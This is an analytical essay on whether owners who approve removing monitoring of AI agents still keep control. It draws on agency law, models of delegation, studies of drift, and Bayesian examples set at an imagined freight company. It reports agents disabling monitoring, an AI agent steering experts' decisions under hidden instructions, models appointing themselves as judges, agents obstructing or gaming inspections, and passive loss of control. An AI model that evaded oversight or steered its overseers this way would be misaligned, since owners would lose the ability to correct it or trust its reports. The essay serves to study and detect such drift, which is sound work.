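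Suppose B is $100,000, and an owner is thinking of investigating less, so that she is informed about 10% of projects instead of 50%.

| Expected gain per project, before the cost of investigating | Weaker agent (e = 0.8, α = 0.75) | Better agent (e = 0.99, α = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner informed about 50% of projects | $80,000 | $97,000 |
| Owner informed about 10% of projects | $64,000 | $94,600 |
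| Loss from knowing less | $16,000 | $2,400 |

With the better agent, she should cut back if it saves her more than $2,400 a project. The share of projects the agent effectively chooses then rises from about 50% to 89%. Aghion and Tirole call this a loss of control that a sensible principal may accept. They also find that, in a sense, the best organizations are always overloaded, with bosses responsible for more than they can look into.

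Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT's business school, is blunter in MIT Sloan's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an excerpt from his 2026 book. He argues that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made. He excludes decisions that need a person, but an owner may have trouble identifying those after the people have gone.

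StrongDM fits this view well, because McCarthy knew which check he was giving up and paid for a substitute. The Swedish hairdresser who works alone and drops the audit fits it even better.

The view is much weaker when the owner has misjudged the agent. If the better agent's α is really 0.5, knowing less costs the owner about $20,200 a project instead of $2,400, and it also makes it harder for her to discover her mistake. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model knows α from the start.

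They also point out that an owner has less reason to step in when several owners share the benefit. Someone who holds a thousandth of a company gets a thousandth of the gain from investigating its managers, but may bear the whole cost. Such shareholders' failure to step in is therefore poor evidence that they approve of how the managers supervise AI agents.

### When competition makes the choice

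The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, describes how people could lose control through their own decisions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the report's account of passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors are doing the same. The decisions then become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is impractical, even though the owners may have approved every step.

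Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines where this could lead in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay he presents as his own view. He describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than its human competitors can, even when those competitors use AI too. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a powerful incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happens throughout the economy, people could lose their leading role in commerce, even though each owner had a good business reason for stepping back.

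Owners' approval can be a poor guide to what they want. Suppose two rival companies each earn $10 million a year while both keep human review. If only one drops it, that company earns $12 million and the other earns $4 million. If both drop it, their mistakes lose them customers and each earns $7 million. Each company earns more by dropping review whatever the other does, so both drop it and each earns $3 million a year less than if both had kept it. Both owners approved the removal with full information, but they would have preferred a rule that made both companies keep review.

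*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, applies a similar argument to whole societies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier paper's claim that incentives could separately pull the economy, culture and the state away from human preferences. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

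This argument has little direct evidence so far. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", but they looked at AI systems that evade or oppose their overseers and left out passive loss. The case for passive loss therefore depends mainly on reasoning about incentives and on examples of companies under pressure.

Anthropic is one example. Its argument against pausing unilaterally is close to the two rivals' position, though its staff still choose the direction of its research.

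Amazon is a partial counterexample, because it reportedly slowed its engineers down after the March 2026 outages despite having plenty of competitors. Customers who cannot order from one store can go to another, so competition gave Amazon a reason to check more. Competition is more likely to weaken a check when the failures it prevents are slow to appear or harm outsiders.

### Drift that everyone approved

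In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how any organization trying to save money and effort can drift toward unsafe work. He pictured daily work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers push away from financial failure and staff push away from overwork. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety boundary, which is hard to see until somebody crosses it. Each person makes a reasonable local adjustment without knowing how much of the safety margin others have already used.

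The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and sent that judgment up through NASA's formal reviews. As the shuttles kept returning safely, damage that had at first been surprising came to be seen as normal.

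Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, a phrase Eric Brandwine later used at Amazon. Brandwine was describing people who take shortcuts, but the engineers Vaughan studied mostly followed the rules, and official approvals helped make the damage seem normal.

Uber's self-driving unit fits both accounts. Its managers switched off Volvo's braking system, delayed their own software's emergency braking and removed the second operator, and they had a separate, defensible reason for each decision. Together, these decisions made one bored person the main protection for a pedestrian in an emergency, without anyone having to choose that outcome.

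Even so, not everyone at Uber approved, as Robbie Miller's email to executives showed. Vaughan's account also fits better than Rasmussen's in one respect, because the NTSB's vice chairman thought a run of good results had helped persuade Uber to drop the observer.

Both accounts are easier to apply after an accident than before one. To an outsider, a company that has dropped ten pointless checks can look just like one that is close to disaster, so the outsider needs some measure of how near the safety boundary is. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands provided such a measure, and it suggests that replacing human approval in Claude Code made users safer, at least against clearly dangerous commands. Removing a check therefore does not always bring an operation closer to the boundary.

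Not every step toward the boundary is drift, because owners may knowingly accept more risk. The case for drift is strong when the owners approved each step but would have rejected all the steps together. At Uber, no one made a decision about the steps as a whole.

### What counts as consent

Under section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, a principal's consent can excuse otherwise disloyal conduct if it meets certain conditions. In getting the consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every fact that the agent knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a specific act or transaction, or a type that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

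DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains that courts read such consent narrowly. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, borrows a comparison from tort law, in which agreeing to a fistfight is not agreeing to have a finger bitten off. She also cites *Seinfeld v. Slager*, a 2012 Delaware case in which shareholders had approved a plan that let directors award themselves stock with no meaningful limit. The court held that this blanket approval did not protect the awards from close review, and the directors had to show that the amounts were fair.

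By that standard, "automate whatever slows us down" is a weak approval. Owners give a much stronger one when they agree to end human review of a named class of software changes after seeing how many faults the replacement misses.

Approval after the event must meet a similar test. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. A company that overlooked Anthropic's email about the new Claude Code default would fail that test, and so would a manager who set a target for code output and never learned that human review was shrinking. According to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, shareholders can clear a disloyal act only if they were fully informed and nobody coerced them. Pressure from competitors would not normally count as coercion,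 so this test would not rule out approval by the two rivals that dropped review.

These rules only partly fit the removal of monitoring, because Section 8.06 concerns duties of loyalty, and a manager who drops a check just to save the owners money is not being disloyal. The rules apply more directly when the manager gains, for instance through a bonus for faster launches. DeMott adds that a principal and an agent can change the agent's duties of care by ordinary agreement, which requires less disclosure. In several cases she describes, art sellers signed contracts that let an auction house cancel a sale at its sole discretion, and the courts enforced those contracts. The Restatement treats agents as persons, so these duties fall on the managers, not the software.

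However, under an exception in Section 8.06, the agent need not disclose facts that the principal has indicated they do not want to know. An owner who tells a manager "just get it done and spare me the details" may therefore give valid consent without knowing much.

Directors have less freedom to remain ignorant. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996 requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and forbids them to knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a shareholder's suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The suit alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Such suits usually fail, because even a weak system is generally enough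 to defeat them. A Delaware board can therefore approve large cuts to monitoring, but it probably cannot end all reporting about a risk central to the business.

If the privacy committee of Meta's board saw how often the automated reviews missed a serious risk, its acceptance of them would mean a lot. It would mean much less if the committee saw only a promise of faster and more consistent reviews, and outsiders cannot tell which it saw. It is also unclear whether Uber's self-driving unit told the chief executive that some employees thought one operator was unsafe.

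Under this approach, it is hard to decide how much information is enough. No owner ever learns everything, and critics of a bad decision can nearly always find a fact that somebody left out. Sometimes the approver lacks facts that nobody withheld on purpose. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes how this can happen when an AI system has already ranked the options and filtered the evidence.

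### Orders, and what informed owners would order

Much of the disagreement is about what drift means. If it means only disobeying orders, then removing monitoring with the owners' approval cannot be drift, though it may make later disobedience harder to notice. If drift also includes departing from what informed owners would order, the owners can approve the removal and still have a company that no longer does what they want.

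The broader meaning is more useful because owners care about results as well as obedience. It is also easier to abuse, because a regulator, a journalist or an ambitious manager can always claim that the owners would agree with them if they knew the facts.

DeMott explains that whether a principal consented is a question of "historical fact, not hypothesis", so an agent cannot defend a disloyal act by arguing that the principal would have agreed. If that defence were allowed, agents would be tempted to act first and hope things turned out well. The Restatement does, however, use a hypothetical to limit an agent's power. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". A manager therefore cannot excuse removing monitoring by guessing that the owners would have liked it, and must stop relying on an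 old approval when there is good reason to think they would now object.

Something similar would work for judging drift. Anyone who suspects that the owners would object if they knew the facts has a reason to tell them and ask, because the owners' reply is better evidence than a guess.

Sweden came close to running this test when its national audit office criticized the end of compulsory audits and the government declined to bring them back. Even if the audit office was right about the harm, the government had seen the criticism, so it is hard to say that the policy had drifted from what the government wanted. This is less clear for the years before the audit office reported, because the government did not yet know what it was approving.

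### Whether the owners can take it back

Removing a check is less serious if the owners can restore it, and the law nearly always lets them. With a few exceptions, Section 3.10 of the Restatement lets a principal revoke an agent's authority even after agreeing not to. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

Somebody also has to be able to do the checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people lose the ability to check AI by supervising it. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, and so is less prepared for the rare failures when a person is needed most. Newcomers may be even worse off, because they may never learn to do the job without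 the machine.

The paper also describes a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers often train AI systems on signals such as whether users approve the output. If tired supervisors approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for writing confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking even harder.

The loss of skill is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. The paper draws on research into other kinds of automation, complaints from programmers and early studies of people using AI. One of these studies found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, which is weak evidence of how well an engineer can review code. The paper also addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Its answer is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that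 a person must follow and authorize as they happen. This difference makes the task harder, but it does not show that people cannot learn it.

If the argument is right, keeping a tedious check does not preserve the skill either. A reviewer who clicks "approve" all day may lose it almost as surely as an engineer at StrongDM who is forbidden to review code. The paper recommends that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI and that employers plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. An owner who removes a check could use the same methods to keep a few people in practice, though this would reduce the savings.

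Chin and colleagues help show what an owner may have lost while keeping the power to revoke. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires the ability to change the goals and a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. They add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another, and that one group can have control while another does not.

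A programmer who uses Claude Code's auto mode gives up control over individual commands but keeps higher-level control over plans and results. An owner who can no longer tell whether an agent is wrong has lost more control than that. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner still has the formal authority to overrule the agent but will seldom have a good reason to use it.

### The November 2026 dispute

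AI company leaders argued about a larger version of the same question in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken up for human agency.

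Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios, which had published Mills's report, stood by it.

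The distinction is sensible, but removing monitoring does not fit neatly into either category. Each removal concerns a task, but Ball worries that many such decisions could add up to a handover nobody chose. Amodei accepts part of this. He wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors without meaningful human supervision, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not say where the line should be. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. If so, the companies agree more on the outcome they want to avoid than on which approvals would lead to it.

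### An approval that nobody renewed

Suppose a company's owners ended human review of its software in January, after a fair test showed that the automated replacement missed 2% of serious faults. The company's agents then produced about 50 serious faults a month, so the owners expected about one a month to get through. By December the agents produce ten times as much code and ten times as many serious faults. A new model writes the code, most of the old reviewers have left, and nobody has asked the owners whether they still approve. Even if the replacement still misses only 2%, about ten serious faults now get through each month.

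If choosing the amount of monitoring is simply part of control, the owners' approval stands until they withdraw it. But they gave it after comparing the cost of review with one missed fault a month, and a careful owner would repeat the comparison if the number rose to ten. They are still exercising control if they know about the increase and do nothing. Without that knowledge, they are relying on a decision about a much smaller operation.

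Someone worried about passive loss of control would ask whether the owners could still restore review in December. They have kept control if they could hire reviewers and survive the delay. But if their rivals have also dropped review and the company would fail by restoring it, the January decision, though well informed, may have been the owners' last real choice about review.

Rasmussen and Vaughan give a reason to distrust the quiet months between tests. If none of the missed faults has caused an outage, managers will be tempted to treat that as proof that the replacement works, and to accept a miss rate of 3% or 4% when someone next measures it. The owners can compare the new rate with January's 2%, provided that somebody runs the same test again.

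The owners do not need to reconsider every approval on a schedule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that oversight should change with the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easy the result is to verify and whether it can be undone. A tenfold rise in output that the company can quickly correct may not need a new decision, but letting the same agents change customers' access rights probably would.

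On the legal view, the owners' January consent covered the kind of review they knew they were ending. The managers should disclose what has changed and ask again once they have good reason to think the owners would object to the December operation. DeMott points out that an agent's authority to deal with outsiders works differently, because it can bind the owner to a later deal the owner no longer wants. The company might therefore have to honor the contracts its managers signed in December, even though the managers could no longer defend themselves by citing the owners' January approval.

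## How approved removal confuses the signs of drift

Owners whose approval has gone out of date would normally learn this from a warning sign, such as an odd purchase or an agent that obstructs an audit. Once they end the monitoring, some of these signs stop appearing, and others appear just as often in companies where nothing is wrong.

An imaginary freight company has AI agents that book trucks, pay suppliers and rent their own computing power. In March the owners end the weekly spending report and the human review of large contracts, because both take longer than the work itself. In October an outside investor wonders whether the agents still do what the owners want.

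### Reports that nobody expects

A missing spending report would have been alarming in February and needed an explanation, but in October it means only that the owners canceled it. Reports the owners did not cancel are more of a problem, because their absence can look approved too. If the agents were also supposed to send a monthly list of customer complaints, and the list stopped coming in June, staff who remember that "the reports were dropped" may assume this was one of them. Sweden's authorities had a similar difficulty once most companies could legally go without an auditor's report.

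AI agents can also switch off monitoring themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic has acknowledged "simple ways to disable monitoring". This differs from the decline in human review at those companies, which managers could see and allowed to continue. But someone who finds only a stretch of unmonitored activity may not be able to tell which happened. A dated list of what the owners ended would help, if someone occasionally compares it with the reports that still arrive.

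### Agents with nothing to resist

An agent has no chance to obstruct inspections if nobody carries them out. Suppose an agent that has drifted has a 50% chance of obstructing each inspection, independently of the others. The chance that it obstructs none is about 1 in 1,000 after ten inspections, 50% after one, and 100% if there are no inspections. An investor who hears that the freight company's agents have never resisted oversight should therefore ask how often anyone tried to oversee them.

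Even frequent inspections reveal little about passive loss of control, because no AI system is opposing anyone. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They found that oversight tends to weaken as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that detecting this requires watching how people respond to the agents.

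An investor could, for example, ask how often managers reject an agent's proposals and how long they take to approve one. But one would also expect the rejection rate to fall if the agents had improved. Bollinger and colleagues describe their methods as exploratory and have not tested them on a confirmed case.

### Growth that the total conceals

Jensen looked for managers who hoarded cash and bought unrelated businesses. An AI agent that expanded unnecessarily might instead use more computing power, but its owners may want it to use more because their business is growing.

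Before March, the freight company spent $200,000 a month on human reviewers and $300,000 on computing. By October, it spends nothing on reviewers and $500,000 on computing, while bookings have risen by a third. The total is unchanged, so the accounts look unremarkable. If computing costs had risen in line with bookings, they would have reached $400,000. The other $100,000 might pay for automated checks, harder jobs or experiments that the agents chose for themselves. The weekly report would have shown which, but the owners ended it too.

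Bollinger and colleagues list budgets, procurement records and regulatory filings among the traces of institutional drift that outsiders can collect. They rate these as easy to obtain but only moderately useful. Pistillo and colleagues propose a more specific measure for AI companies, the amount of computing power that agents can allocate to experiments at their discretion. That would be more informative than the total bill, though a sensible owner might deliberately grant a large allowance. The company would also have to keep at least one spending report to measure it.

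### The owner's motive and the agent's

The investor might see that a company has dismissed its overseers and bought a lot of computing power, and conclude that its agents are gathering power for themselves, when the owners may only have wanted to save on salaries. The investor could also make the opposite mistake of seeing the owners' motive and looking no further, even though the agents had been pressing for the same change.

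Owners want to save money whether or not their agents are sound. If they would have ended the review for that reason in either case, their decision gives no information about the agents, and the investor should be as suspicious as before the removal.

Owners may remove some monitoring as much out of familiarity with the AI as for the savings. For *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly engineering students, to judge an AI system's answers about seven short videos. After each video, participants rated their trust in the system and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject its help, use it but check the result, or leave the task to it entirely.

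People who trusted the system more were willing to delegate more. But even after allowing for trust, the odds of choosing a greater degree of delegation rose by about 22% with each task, enough to more than triple them between the first task and the seventh. The study was small, the result was exploratory, and participants only said what they would do. Still, if owners behave the same way, some will give up a check because they have become used to their agents, without having learned anything new about how reliable the agents are.

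### The size of the two effects

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10% of AI-run organizations have drifted. Owners end monitoring in 60% of the drifted organizations, where something inside may be pushing for it, and in 50% of the sound ones, where the savings are reason enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an organization has drifted if its owners have ended monitoring:

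(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.06 / 0.51 ≈ 12%.

Learning of the removal raises the estimated chance of drift only from 10% to about 12%, so an investor who took it as proof of drift would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

This result depends mainly on how often sound organizations also remove monitoring. If only 10% of them did, the chance of drift after a removal would be 40%. Faster AI gives a larger share of sound organizations a reason to remove monitoring, so a removal should become weaker evidence of drift as removals become more common.

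The loss of later evidence matters much more. Suppose monitoring catches 80% of drift within a year and never raises a false alarm. If an organization with a 10% chance of drift gets through a year with nothing found, that chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2%.

After removing monitoring, the owners might have only customer complaints and the annual accounts to help them detect drift. If those catch 10% of drift, a year with no sign of drift lowers the chance that it has occurred only from 10% to 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9%.

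Both effects appear together in a group of 1,000 organizations, of which 100 have drifted:

| | Monitoring kept | Monitoring ended |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted organizations | 40 | 60 |
| Sound organizations | 450 | 450 |
| Chance of drift at the start | 8% | 12% |
| Drifted organizations that get through a year with nothing found | 8 | 54 |
| Chance of drift after a clean year | 2% | 11% |

At the start, organizations that ended monitoring are about one and a half times as likely to have drifted as those that kept it. After a year in which owners see no signs of drift, the organizations that ended it are about six times as likely to have drifted. Nearly all of the increase comes from the difference in what the owners could see.

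If each year's chance of detection were independent, about 15 clean years under the weaker monitoring would provide as much reassurance as one under the stronger. The real number is probably higher, because a problem that escapes notice one year will often escape the next for the same reason. The example also assumes the number of drifted organizations is fixed. But owners who find drift can correct it, so ending monitoring may cause more drift as well as hide existing cases.

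### When an AI agent made the case

The 60% and 50% in the example apply to removals in general. The inference changes if an AI agent proposed the removal or supplied the only data in favor of it.

An agent's proposal to remove human review may mean little by itself. If the owners ask what is slowing the company down, a sound agent will often name human review, because that is often the right answer. Suppose 90% of drifted agents and 80% of sound ones would give that answer. Hearing it raises the chance that the agent has drifted only from 10% to 11%. An agent that brings up the subject unasked, while doing something else, is more worrying. If 5% of drifted agents and 1% of sound ones would do that, the chance rises from 10% to 36%. These percentages are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

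The owners' approval is reassuring partly because it suggests that they looked at the facts and made up their own minds. If all the facts came from the agent whose monitoring was in question, the owners may only be repeating the agent's opinion, and an outsider who treats the two as independent will count the same opinion twice.

The best evidence of how far an agent can shape an expert's decision is the Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says that much work with AI agents assumes the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested whether experts do make those decisions.

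Fifty analysts experienced in working out causes from data each spent about an hour with Claude Code, estimating how much an advice program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended whether to expand the program. The analysis required four decisions about method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. Each had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that answer, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer.

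The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip had determined that side, so without the agent's influence the figure would have been about 50%. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the rate ranged from 81% for decisions about which farms to include in the estimate to 92% for decisions about how to measure productivity.

Some analysts stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument. They changed their choice 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

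The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favored expanding the program, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favored the alternative. In the main analysis, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers think the analysts were harder to sway at that stage because they already had an estimate and could compare it with a set threshold.

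But the agent had helped determine the estimate. Its positions on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the program, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This exploratory analysis suggests that a fixed threshold offers limited protection if an agent influences the estimate that the owner checks against it.

### Steering without a false statement

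The same thing could happen in a decision about monitoring. Suppose the freight company's owners will end contract review only if the automated replacement misses fewer than 2% of serious faults. In a test on 1,000 such faults, it misses 30, or 3%, and fails. The agent then argues that 200 of the faults were really minor, including 18 of those the replacement missed. If the owners agree, the replacement has missed 12 of 800 serious faults, or 1.5%, and passes. Each reclassification might be reasonable, and an auditor who checked the agent's report for lies would find none.

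TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's own judgment. This is fair, since both answers to each question were defensible and nobody in the trial had to accept a bad one. For someone interpreting an approval, however, it matters that most of the analysts would have made the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. Their decisions were better evidence of which side the agent had taken than of what they would have chosen without it.

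The trial was also limited to one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers deliberately made the agent's preferences strong enough to measure. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Owners deciding whether to end monitoring would have more at stake than analysts working on a fictional farm program.

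Working without an agent isn't obviously safer. Six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without one made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 were less experienced on average, so the difference may not be due to the agent.

Herdağdelen and colleagues did not test whether agents tend to favor less monitoring. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports a related preference in two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were asked to design ways of evaluating work in 30 scenarios from fields such as contract arbitration and AI safety review. The models tended to appoint their own model as the most authoritative judge. Either familiarity or self-interest could explain this. Whatever the reason, an owner who lets an agent design the replacement check may end up with a checker that shares the agent's blind spots.

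Every copy of a model would also share a preference like this, so a real model might nudge thousands of companies the same way, whereas the coin flips in the trial pushed different analysts in different directions. If many owners then approved the same removal, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the removal was wise than if each had decided independently.

### Tracing the proposal and the data

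An investigator could start by finding out who first suggested the removal. Records of what the agents told managers are a better source for this than the managers' memories. In the Anthropic trial, most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

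People are often poor judges of what has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed real estate agents and students listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the professionals as strongly as the students, but the students admitted it and the professionals largely denied it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which manipulative AI agents made people rate harmful options higher and the best options lower, but the participants found those agents about as sound and informative as neutral ones. So an owner who sincerely says "nobody talked me into it" may be wrong.

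Records of who made the suggestion are less useful in a company where agents prepare most documents, because an agent will have contributed to nearly every proposal, good or bad. It would help if the owners wrote down their own view, and what evidence would change it, before consulting an agent. This might not make them harder to persuade, since analysts who had already stated a preference still often switched, but it would show what they thought beforehand.

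The investigator should also ask whether anyone checked the agent's figures against the original records. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that some agents analyze the same numbers differently when the numbers seem to be about a different subject. The paper also notes that companies rarely record the beliefs that guide an agent's choices. An agent that expects human review to be wasteful might therefore analyze a test of human review differently from a test of something else, even if no one told it to.

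A recalculation by a person or by another company's model would reveal some of these choices, but not data that the agent never recorded. A sound agent may also be the only source of data because nobody else was collecting any. The fact that an agent is the only source therefore shows how far the approval can be relied on, but not whether the agent has drifted.

### Whether the cheap checks went too

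An owner who wants to save money should first drop checks that cost a lot and find little. Suppose the freight company's full contract review cost $200,000 a month, while a clerk could read 50 randomly chosen contracts for $2,000 and give the owners a rough idea of the error rate. Saving money explains why the owners ended the full review much better than it would explain why they ended the clerk's sample too. If they did end the sample, the investor should ask who suggested ending it.

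Carelessness is the obvious alternative explanation. Owners often neglect cheap, informative checks without encouragement from an AI system, as Uber's managers did with the video of their operators. An owner may also close a whole department without noticing that one of its tasks was worth keeping.

The presence of cheap checks is not fully reassuring either, because an agent trying to avoid attention would have little reason to object to a check it always passes.

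### Bringing a check back

Owners can restore a check temporarily and see what happens. The freight company could ask outside reviewers to read 150 randomly chosen contracts from the months without review. If 2% of the contracts from those months contained a serious fault, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The company could also send a random tenth of its new contracts through human review for a month and compare the results with the rest.

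A review of the agents' records lets owners see resistance to oversight again. Agents that promptly hand over complete records are behaving as they should. If records are missing or an agent finds reasons to postpone the review, the owners have a warning sign they couldn't get without monitoring.

A sound agent can appear to resist review. It may truthfully say that the review will delay shipments, but objecting openly is different from obstructing. The review may also be slow because the company has dismissed its reviewers.

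An agent's cooperation can also mislead the owners. The agent may work more carefully while it knows someone is checking, so the old contracts are better evidence than the new ones. It may also cooperate fully because it believes it has nothing to hide. If its habits have drifted from what the owners want without any intent to deceive, the owners will learn this only from what the reviewers find in the contracts.

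Chiatti and colleagues suggest making such changes easier to follow by recording what people hand over to an AI system, what they check afterwards and when they take control back. They have not yet built or tested this.

### Planted flaws

Owners can also measure what their remaining checks would catch. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws in their agents' work, such as a code change containing a backdoor, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

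US regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration adds false images of weapons to live X-rays at airports to see how often screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples, whose results only the tester knows, alongside samples from real patients, or face sanctions.

The result would replace one of the invented numbers in the probability example. If the freight company planted 100 faulty contracts and its remaining checks found 80, a quiet year would be good evidence that little was wrong, but if they found only 10, it would be almost no evidence.

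Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much a company catches in ordinary work, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The planted flaws also have to resemble the real ones. A company that plants forged invoices learns how well it detects forged invoices, but not whether its agents are gradually favoring suppliers the owners would have rejected. Someone must also remove every planted flaw before it does harm.

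Pistillo and colleagues suggest a second version for the managers who approve decisions. The company would give them deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many they override. One could be a proposal to cut monitoring, with an error in the supporting figures. If the managers approved it without asking for the data, their earlier approvals would be less reassuring.

Important decisions are rare, so a company can plant only a few false ones before its managers become suspicious. If the managers override four out of five planted decisions, their true override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The company also couldn't tell from a low score whether an agent had steered the managers on the real decision, because managers who were just tired or too trusting would do as badly.
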